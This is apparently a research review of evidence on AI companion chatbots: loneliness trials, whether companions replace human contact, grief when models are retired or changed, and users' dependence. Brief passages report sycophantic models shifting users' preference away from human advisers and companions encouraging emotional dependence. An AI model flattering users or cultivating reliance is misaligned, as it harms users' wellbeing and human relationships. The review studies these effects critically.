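Kirk and colleagues did ask whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions about problems, which is closer to a measure of wanting. They combined this with a question about acting on the AI's advice to get a reliance score. Warm models raised that score by 2.7 points, less than half their effect on sadness. Discussing emotional matters raised it much more than warmth did, and the gap between emotional and policy conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last.

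Demand for future companionship also measures wanting more closely than sadness does, but it is an intention, and nobody checked whether people acted on it. A summary of a talk by Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, goes further and describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The trial can't show that people sought more companionship, because the researchers fixed the number of sessions.

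### From four assigned weeks to years of chosen use

Some of the most striking comparisons in the trial are between people who talked to the model for a month and people who had a single session. After one session, 28% said goodbye to the model, against 44% after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe the month-long group as twice as likely to say goodbye, but the odds doubled, while the share of people rose by a little over half. The trial didn't randomly assign people to these two groups, and people willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for one. Saying goodbye is also more natural after twenty conversations, just as an employee is more likely to say goodbye to colleagues after a month than after a day.

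The researchers paid participants to keep turning up, so the trial couldn't test whether anyone found it hard to stop. Participants also couldn't open the model at midnight after a quarrel, when, according to attachment theory, a companion would matter most. The trial may therefore have missed benefits of a freely available companion, along with much of the dependence it might cause.

People who choose their own companions can leave when they stop enjoying them, and some do. In the interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one person had used a therapeutic chatbot daily for six months to make sense of social situations, then found that they no longer needed it. Others came to use their companions more. One participant created a character to help with a new job in healthcare and eventually began calling her a friend. A month of scheduled sessions could not have shown whether a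 person's use would end or grow.

A little evidence comes from longer studies. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose while their motivation to use it and their positive attitudes towards it declined. That resembles a gap between wanting and liking, but their negative attitudes declined too, so their feelings about AI may simply have faded. Average dependence rose only from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, still near the minimum. Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI but reached only 439 of them about a year later, and the missing users may be the ones who lost interest.

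People who choose to use a companion for years would also differ from the people in the trial. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the models less engaging but were keener on AI companionship by the end. Participants who already used AI heavily scored 20 points higher on future demand than those who rarely or never used it. However, Kirk and colleagues found no evidence that the warm, emotional conversations affected any of these groups more than others. Heavy users seem to respond more strongly to AI in general, so selection alone could produce a wide gap between wanting and liking among them.

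### Measuring the gap in one user

The man with the nightly habit could collect better evidence about himself than a weekly question about sadness would give him. Each evening, he would rate how strongly he wanted to open the app before opening it, and half an hour after closing it, how much he had enjoyed the conversation and how calm he felt. His phone would record how often he opened the app at other times, to detect any wanting he didn't notice.

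Suppose a user's average enjoyment fell from 70 to 50 out of 100 between January and June. If he still ended most evenings calm and opened the app no more often than before, the companion has probably become familiar, as a spouse does in a long marriage. If he was opening it six times a day instead of once and no longer felt calmer afterwards, he wants it more while liking it less and benefiting less from it. The next test would be whether he can cut down when he tries. Even if he can't, he may want to keep the habit, like Frankfurt's willing addict.

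## Testing whether companion use adds to or replaces human contact

A man can enjoy every conversation with his AI companion and still see less of his friends. If the companion is a secure base, attachment theory predicts that he will see more of them, because feeling safer should make it easier to ring his sister, accept an invitation or make up after a quarrel. If the companion is a replacement, he will tell it what he used to tell other people, and see them less. It might also comfort him at bedtime and leave the rest of his life unchanged.

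Loneliness scores alone can't show whether a companion adds to or replaces human contact. A user might feel less lonely because the companion has made him bolder with people, or because it has taken their place. A good test therefore also has to count calls, visits or meals with others. If the companion had replaced people, he would see fewer of them, but he would feel lonelier only if it was a poor substitute.

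### Relief after a single conversation

The results most favourable to companions come from experiments that measured loneliness before and after a conversation. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a companion and varied its instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. Fifteen minutes with the friendly version helped about as much as talking to a person.

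The researchers then had about 1,100 people rate their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. One group talked to the companion daily and the rest did not. Loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among those who used it, according to an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. But the relief followed each conversation and did not build up over the week.

The week of loneliness ratings is good evidence of comfort, which a safe haven provides. A secure base should also change what people do after the conversation ends, which the ratings don't measure.

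### Two or three weeks against another activity

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues recruited nearly 300 first-semester students to compare an AI companion with a human stranger, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). For two weeks, one group texted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

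UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after writing in the journal. Two weeks later, however, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the result. In UBC Psychology's account of the study, Li suggests that people can get a lot from a chatbot but never have the chance to give something back.

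A simpler explanation is that the students with human partners had gained an acquaintance. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal.

The result counts somewhat against the secure-base account. The first weeks of university offer many chances to make friends, so students who felt safer should have made more friends and become less lonely. The result doesn't support the replacement account either, because students with the chatbot did about as well as those with the journal. Sam seems to have improved their evenings without leaving them with fewer friends.

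In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the companion as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. If that pattern is real, companion use could affect the people who most want company even if the average effect is zero.

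One trial had a better result. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes 120 severely lonely college students, half of whom followed a detailed plan for using Replika. The plan included regularly sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. This was closer to guided self-help than to ordinary use, so the plan may explain some of the improvement.

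### A month of ChatGPT and the choice of confidant

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, working with OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

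In a trial of ChatGPT, participants who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, as The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) reported. Because they chose how much to use it, the link could reflect existing differences between heavier and lighter users. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues used the same trial to ask participants, before and after the month, whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose both a human and a chatbot.

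| Assigned topic | Chose a human, before and after | Chose AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

After a month of personal conversations, the share of people choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points and the share choosing AI rose by 11.6. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning each good experience makes people more likely to choose it again. They point out that many people find this support by accident, for example when they ask for help with a tense email and end up venting about a colleague.

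The rise in participants choosing AI could be harmless by itself. Because they could choose both AI and humans, someone might have added a confidant, as people do when they make a new friend. The fall in participants choosing humans is better evidence of replacement because it is harder to explain that way. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the personal group still chose a human at the end, and nobody checked whom they actually talked to.

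Shi and colleagues also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding the rest mainly for missed tasks or surveys. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of another. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but that can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

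Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with much shorter conversations. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. People who talked to the kind of partner they had not originally wanted shifted towards it, whether it was an AI or a human.

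After talking with a stranger, participants also rated the stranger as 1.23 points less judgmental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. An experience like this could revise an insecure person's working models. A pleasant conversation with an AI raised people's opinion of AI, but it gave them no new evidence about how a human would react.

An AI's sycophancy may also affect the shift. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people preferred close friends and family to the AI as a source of advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic model than with a neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the rest of the trial. People with few social ties were no more affected than others.

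### The French trial

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a much larger trial that measured what people did as well as how they felt. The trial included 12,365 French adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Half were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, and the other half carried on as usual.

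The economists had set out two opposing predictions in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). AI conversations might strengthen relationships by helping people cope with their emotions, in which case people would eat fewer meals alone and meet friends and relatives more often. If AI is a convenient alternative to company, the opposite would happen. These predictions closely match the secure-base and replacement accounts, although the plan does not mention attachment theory.

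The *Questionnaire* asked people how many times in the past seven days they had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone, and met friends or relatives from outside their household. Such events are easier to count than closeness, and they are at least correlated with wellbeing. In *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire* (2026), Prati and Senik report that the number of meals people shared was strongly related to their loneliness and life satisfaction in three waves of a French survey.

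The results favoured replacement. People assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and more so than the control group rated theirs, so a company that measured only enjoyment would have missed these effects.

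The conversations replaced human contact without meeting people's need for company, since otherwise those who dined alone more often should not have felt lonelier. Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation, because people could keep the conversations to a few minutes. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. In that case the AI would reduce contact by affecting people's mood, rather than by becoming a friend they preferred to others.

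The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Fréget and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone had a standard deviation of 2.5 a week, an effect of that size would be 0.15 dinners a week, or about one extra dinner alone every seven weeks. An effect could therefore be statistically clear but too small for most people to notice. A small average effect could also come from large effects on a few people.

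Take-up also affects the size of the measured effect. The instruction substantially raised social and emotional use of AI, but some people will have ignored it, and some in the control group will have confided in AI anyway. The plan compares people by assigned group regardless of what they did, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the effect. If the instruction made only half of the group start talking to AI daily, the effect on those people would be about twice the average. Participants reported their own number of days at the end, but they had little reason to exaggerate because the instructions offered a bonus for finishing and reporting any number.

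Dropout could also distort the result. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose a fifth of their participants. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout did not differ between the groups, but they planned a check called Lee bounds in case it did in the full trial. If 85% of the conversation group and 80% of the control group finished, the researchers would remove the loneliest 6% or so of the conversation group's finishers, to make the two completion rates equal, and calculate the effect. They would then put those people back, remove the least lonely 6% and calculate it again. If the result holds both times, it does not depend on who dropped out.

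A more serious doubt is whether AI caused the harm. Both groups recorded each day whether they had talked to AI about personal matters, so keeping a record can't explain the difference. But only one group was told to discuss their feelings and worries every day. That could make some people feel worse regardless of who or what was listening, as emotional topics may have done in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A third French group that wrote about personal matters in a notebook would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effect of the topic.

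A defender of the secure-base account could also object that the trial tested conversation and not attachment. Most people probably don't become attached to a chatbot in 28 days because a survey company asked them to talk to it. The objection is sound, but the trial still doesn't support the secure-base account. Its defenders would have to show that users who do become attached eventually have more dinners than they did before, not fewer.

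### What happened when people gave up AI

Another way to test for replacement is to take AI away and see whether people have more contact with each other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

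Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also interacted with others in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). In daily reports, the difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. Neither time spent working nor mood changed significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

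Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. AI may therefore replace human contact by removing reasons to ask for help, even among people who would never confide in it. For companion users, this is another possible drawback, unrelated to attachment.

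Dropout makes the result less certain than it looks. In the two-week group, 86% of participants finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. Applying Lee bounds would remove either the loneliest or the least lonely finishers from the two-week group, about 13% of them. That could move the group's average loneliness by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, more than twice the measured effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting works only if the information they had about participants explains who left.

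Everyone in the study had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. People who could not bear to lose a companion would have refused, so the benefits may not extend to them. If a companion were someone's secure base, losing it should make that person less willing to approach others, at least at first, but this effect would not show up in a study of people who mostly use ChatGPT for work.

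### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | About 1,100 online participants | 1 week | No companion | Lower after conversations |
| Li and colleagues | Nearly 300 new students | 2 weeks | A sentence a day in a journal | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
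| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies measured. De Freitas and colleagues measured relief after a conversation, while the French questionnaire asked how lonely people had felt over the past two weeks. Both results could be true of the same person, who might feel better each night after talking to his companion but lonelier over the month because he has called his friends less.

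The comparison group also matters. Using a companion looks better than doing nothing when people rate their loneliness that evening, but no better than keeping a journal when they rate it two weeks later. The French trial had no alternative activity such as journaling, so it is unclear how much of its result comes from dwelling on personal matters. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, all the groups being compared used ChatGPT, so the comparisons would not show any effect the groups shared.

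The smaller trials could also have missed an effect like the French one. Guingrich and Graziano's study had about 90 people in each group, which gives a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.4 standard deviations or more. The trial by Fang and colleagues had groups of about 330, which lowers that threshold to roughly 0.2. If the harm in France was nearer 0.1, all the "no difference" results are compatible with it. They do make a large average effect unlikely, whether helpful or harmful.

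Whether people choose to talk to an AI may also matter. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated the AI as better than a human only if they had wanted an AI beforehand. Another model scored the conversations and rated the AI about equally empathetic to everyone, so the difference lay in how people received it. The French trial assigned chatbot conversations to people whether or not they wanted them, including some who needed a video on how to use a chatbot. People who seek out an AI companion might get more from it, but trials can't establish this by looking at who uses a chatbot most, because that reintroduces selection bias.

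How much human contact people already have could matter most. A new student with no friends nearby has few dinners with others to give up, while a typical French adult has more. This might explain why severely lonely students benefited from Replika. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. But that fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people who are unusually lonely when a study starts tend to be somewhat less lonely later anyway.

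The trials give little support to the secure-base account. None found that talking to an AI led people to see more of others, and in the two that tracked contact most directly, people had less contact when they used AI or more when they didn't. The trials give more support to the replacement account, but mainly for general chatbots, and the average effects were small. A clinician could reasonably ask whether a heavy user still eats with his friends, but could not infer from these trials that he has stopped.

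### What four weeks cannot show

No trial here assigned people to use AI for longer than four weeks. Most friendships would survive a month of unanswered messages, though perhaps not a year. Four weeks is also too short for most people to form an attachment, so the trials provide little evidence about the users for whom an AI could most plausibly serve as a secure base. The early loss of contact could grow, or disappear once the novelty wore off. Folk and Dunn followed people for a year, but did not randomly assign their chatbot use.

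Researchers could run a longer trial without forcing anyone to talk to a machine every day. They could recruit people who want a companion, give half of them a free subscription immediately and make the others wait a year. Every month they would measure participants' attachment anxiety and record their meals, calls and visits with other people. They would also ask a friend or relative of each participant whether they were seeing the participant more or less. This trial would get harder to run as AI spreads, because fewer people would be willing or able to wait. Zhao and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly have to study what happens when existing users stop.

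## Interpreting grief when a companion is changed or withdrawn

The people in the study by Zhao and colleagues had agreed to give up AI, but users have no choice when a company alters or closes their companion, and some grieve. Under attachment theory, their grief isn't proof that they had become too dependent, because people also grieve for those to whom they were securely attached.

### What attachment theory predicts after a loss

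Bowlby and the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes described how adults typically respond to a death. People first feel some numbness, then enter a phase of protest, in which they yearn for the dead person, search for them and feel angry with anyone who might be to blame. When searching fails, they despair and lose interest in ordinary life. Gradually they reorganise, revising their working models to fit a life without the person and turning to other relationships and plans. The phases overlap, and people move back and forth between them.

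Bowlby thought two unusual courses of grief were signs of insecurity. Some people remain in protest and despair for years, which he associated with anxious attachment. Others show no grief for a long time, which he associated with compulsive self-reliance.

Later research supports the first idea better than the second. In 2002 George Bonanno and colleagues reported on 205 older Americans interviewed before their spouse died and for up to 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had little depression at any point, so staying calm after a loss is too common to be a sign of trouble. Those whose grief became chronic tended to have been more dependent before the death. For users of AI companions, this suggests that how long grief lasts matters more than how intense it is in the first week.

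### Replika's update and the arrival of GPT-5

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed the app's erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

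In *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues treated both updates as natural experiments, meaning events outside the researchers' control that affect many people at once. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles gives these figures:

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
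| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, especially among Replika users. Users did not choose when the updates came, so troubles in their own lives are unlikely to explain the rise.

But these are percentages of posts, and unhappy people may post more. If every unhappy Replika user had started posting four times as often and nobody's feelings had changed, the negative share would have risen from 13% to about 37%. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit posters are self-selecting and more likely to be heavy users, and that he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. The mental health figures come from words such as "depressed", not from clinical assessments, and some of these users may have been depressed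 before the update.

Many of the posts could also have come from anger at losing a paid feature. To separate grief from disappointment, the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet, or another favourite such as an app, car or game character. De Freitas reports that users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. This is good evidence that they saw the companion as more than a product, although people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

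De Freitas also reports controlled experiments in which updates caused separation distress, not just disappointment, when they disrupted the AI's perceived identity. This would explain how users can feel they have lost a companion while their account and chat history remain intact.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

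Many of the protesters had reasons to object other than grief, or in addition to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks; some did both. Users also objected to losing the right to choose a model.

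*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used an AI model to classify 61,846 posts collected from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% said that nothing else was as good. A post could count towards two reasons.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protests as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This interpretation is too simple, given the reasons for protesting that Lai and Wu found. A novelist could miss GPT-4o as a friend and also be right that its replacement writes worse dialogue.

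Posting peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. The decline could mean that protest gave way to reorganisation, or that campaigners gave up. Wu counted posts and did not track how individual users felt over time. Protest had already brought the model back once, so people who protested again in February had some reason to think it would work. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence that they could not accept the loss.

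*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-term effects in 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The community's mood had been improving before GPT-5, dropped only slightly at its release, and then worsened slowly over the following months. After a single loss, one would expect a sharp fall and then a recovery, but more disruptions followed the release. In September, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation.

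Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. The disruptions rarely ended their relationships. Many moved their companion to another service by copying its instructions and records of past conversations, and some preferred GPT-5. One said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". However, the researchers recruited mainly through companion communities, which people who had given up on their companions may already have left.

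### When a service closes or bars its users

A closure is more final than an update. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks studied how its users responded. According to Lai, they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who thought their companion could move to another service tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it could exist only in Soulmate grieved as they would after a death. The same closure could therefore seem like an inconvenience or a bereavement, depending on whether a user believed the companion could survive it.

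Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s could have been an especially informative natural experiment. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit teenagers to two hours a day, then reduce the limit until the ban took effect by 25 November 2025. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost access. No published study appears to have compared teenagers before and after the ban.

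*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health until they were barred as a minor. Another had a panic attack after waking to find a site unavailable. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so these accounts can't show how most teenagers reacted.

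A better study could compare users who were just under 18 when the ban began with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in sleep, mood or time with friends would probably be due to the ban. Some teenagers would have evaded the ban because it was easy to sign up with a false age (*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, 2026), and that would make its effect look smaller than it was.

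Adult users later faced a possible loss of their own. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) reported that the company agreed in December to sell its business to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. If a court approves the sale, adults will keep their characters and chats, but the new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Adult users spent the seven weeks between the two announcements not knowing whether their companions would survive.

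### Endings that users think they can reverse

Such uncertainty may prolong grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it, for instance by loading old conversations into a new system. One user did this repeatedly, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again".

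Attachment theory can explain this behaviour, because people keep searching while a return seems possible. After an update the companion still answers to the same name, so a user can't easily be sure it has gone. Grief researchers call this an ambiguous loss. A user stuck this way might recover faster if the company said plainly that the old version would never return.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that users who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on. That doesn't show that a chance to end it would help everyone, since people who delete a companion may already have been ready to leave. The finding is also less clear-cut because the researchers' summary lists repeated attempts to fix the loss as a common response even among people who chose to end the relationship.

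The researchers found that no major platform had planned an ending, so they designed prototypes of better endings. They drew their companion as a cloud, which users would expect to disperse. When a shy user contacts a friend, the app suggests that it may be time to finish. It then reviews what the user has learned and marks the ending with a shared ritual. The designs draw partly on Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model, in which bereaved people alternate between facing their loss and rebuilding their lives.

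The prototypes are illustrations, and the researchers did not test whether they reduce distress. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait, but calls its account of causes and effects speculative. A built-in ending would take a companion away from someone like the widowed teacher, who wants to keep hers.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their data with them and offering emotional support to those who leave. A saved history could help one user continue elsewhere, but it could keep another trying to revive a companion that never seems quite right.

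### Why grief doesn't reveal dependence

The widowed teacher endorses her reliance on her companion, while the postgraduate student rejects his. Both would probably be upset if their companions disappeared, and they might send the company almost identical messages.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 attached users are dependent and the other 80 are secure. When the company withdraws the companion, 18 of the dependent users and 64 of the secure users grieve. Of the 82 users who grieve, 22% are dependent, compared with 20% of all attached users, so a user's grief is almost no evidence of dependence. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever grief is nearly as common among secure users as among dependent ones.

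A user who shows little grief may still be dependent. An avoidant user may suppress grief, and another user may feel little because he has already moved to another app.

The following weeks and months are more informative, because failure to recover is one sign of dependence. Before an adult can be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder, one major psychiatric manual requires at least six months to have passed since the death, and another requires a year. The Reddit comparisons by De Freitas and colleagues ended after 30 days, far too early to identify anyone whose grief would last. Slow recovery is also weaker evidence of dependence if the company has hinted that the companion may return.

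Lasting trouble functioning is another sign of dependence. Many people sleep badly or miss a day's work after a loss, but a user who still can't work or look after himself two months later may have relied on the companion to cope with ordinary life. An assessor would need to check how he managed before he had the companion, because he may have been depressed all along.

It also matters whether the student can use other support. The teacher could ring her daughter or go to choir practice. If the student has friends who would answer but can't bring himself to write to them without the companion's approval, he is dependent in a way that can't be seen from his grief alone. A user who has nobody to ring may be isolated rather than dependent.

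Relief some weeks after a companion is changed or withdrawn is the most direct sign that the user would reject their reliance on it. A student might miss the companion badly for two weeks, then notice that he is sleeping better and feel glad that it is gone. But relief can also mislead, because he may be persuading himself that he never wanted what he can no longer have.

One way to check would be to offer him the companion again and see whether he turns it down. OpenAI made such an offer when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but it did so only days after removing the model, before most users could have found out whether they were better off without it.

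## Asking users whether they endorse their reliance

A user who declines a company's offer to restore his AI companion gives better evidence of what he wants than he would by answering a survey. Companies rarely make such offers, so most evidence about whether users endorse their reliance comes from what they write online.

### Users who value the relationship

The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 27,000 members, who discuss their relationships with AI partners. For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts. In 25.4% of them the writer described a clear net benefit to their life, and in 3.0% a clear net harm. Emotional dependency came up in 9.5% of posts and avoidance of real relationships in 4.3%. In 25.8% of posts, writers planned to continue, and in 0.7% they planned to cut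 down or quit.

One member with borderline personality disorder found talking to people exhausting because they were constantly looking for signs of dislike. Talking to the companion was restful and left them more energy for human friends, and they thought they could live without it. Another member panicked at the thought of losing a companion and wrote, "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care". This member is close to Frankfurt's willing addict, who is dependent and content to be so.

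These percentages are shares of posts, not users, so a member who posts every week counts many times. Only 30.7% of the posts discussed the companion's overall effect on the writer's life, and about 83% of those described a clear benefit. The sample misses people who left disappointed and no longer post, and it favors posts that other members liked. The classification is also rough, since agreement between the two AI models was only moderate.

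In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight forums about AI companions, using search terms that favoured relationships and attachment. Even so, only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot.

### Users who try to stop

Other forums attract people who want to quit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities, including some devoted to addiction. In every one, the writer described their own use of a chatbot as addictive. The researchers could sort 224 of them into three types:

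- Escapist roleplay (125 entries): the person becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often to escape from daily life.
- Pseudosocial companion (86 entries): the person treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist.
- Epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries): the person compulsively asks the chatbot questions.

The largest group was therefore absorbed in stories, and many of its members may not have been attached to any one companion. A test that measured only attachment would miss some of the people who most want to stop.

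Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom of addiction. Among those, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. Relapse is the most relevant to endorsement because it means someone tried to cut down and failed. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, could not enjoy old hobbies, and got stress relief only from the chats. That person probably would not endorse their dependence, though we can't tell from a single post whether they would say the same a month later.

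In 79 entries, people rated ways of stopping. Simply trying to break the habit helped 13 people and did not help 15. Hobbies and substitutes such as writing or gaming helped in 18 of 19 cases among people absorbed in roleplay. Spending more time with people helped all four companion users who rated it, but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that people who want to stop have different unmet needs.

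Shen and colleagues selected people who called themselves addicted, so their study can't show how common addiction is. Averaging their results with those from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wouldn't help, because nobody knows how many users each forum represents.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions from 248,830 posts in seven communities. They inferred signs of addiction from the text, using Griffiths's six components. But they renamed one component, tolerance, "attachment to chatbot", so a user could show a sign of addiction just by being attached. They also linked disrupted daily life more often to AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than to the other roles, which is a reason not to assume that romance is the main danger.

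### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Conversations can contain evidence that people would never post on a forum. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. An AI model rated each conversation, and the researchers saw only summaries.

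The researchers also rated signs of attachment and reliance. Severe reliance meant that the user seemed unable to function without AI. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200.

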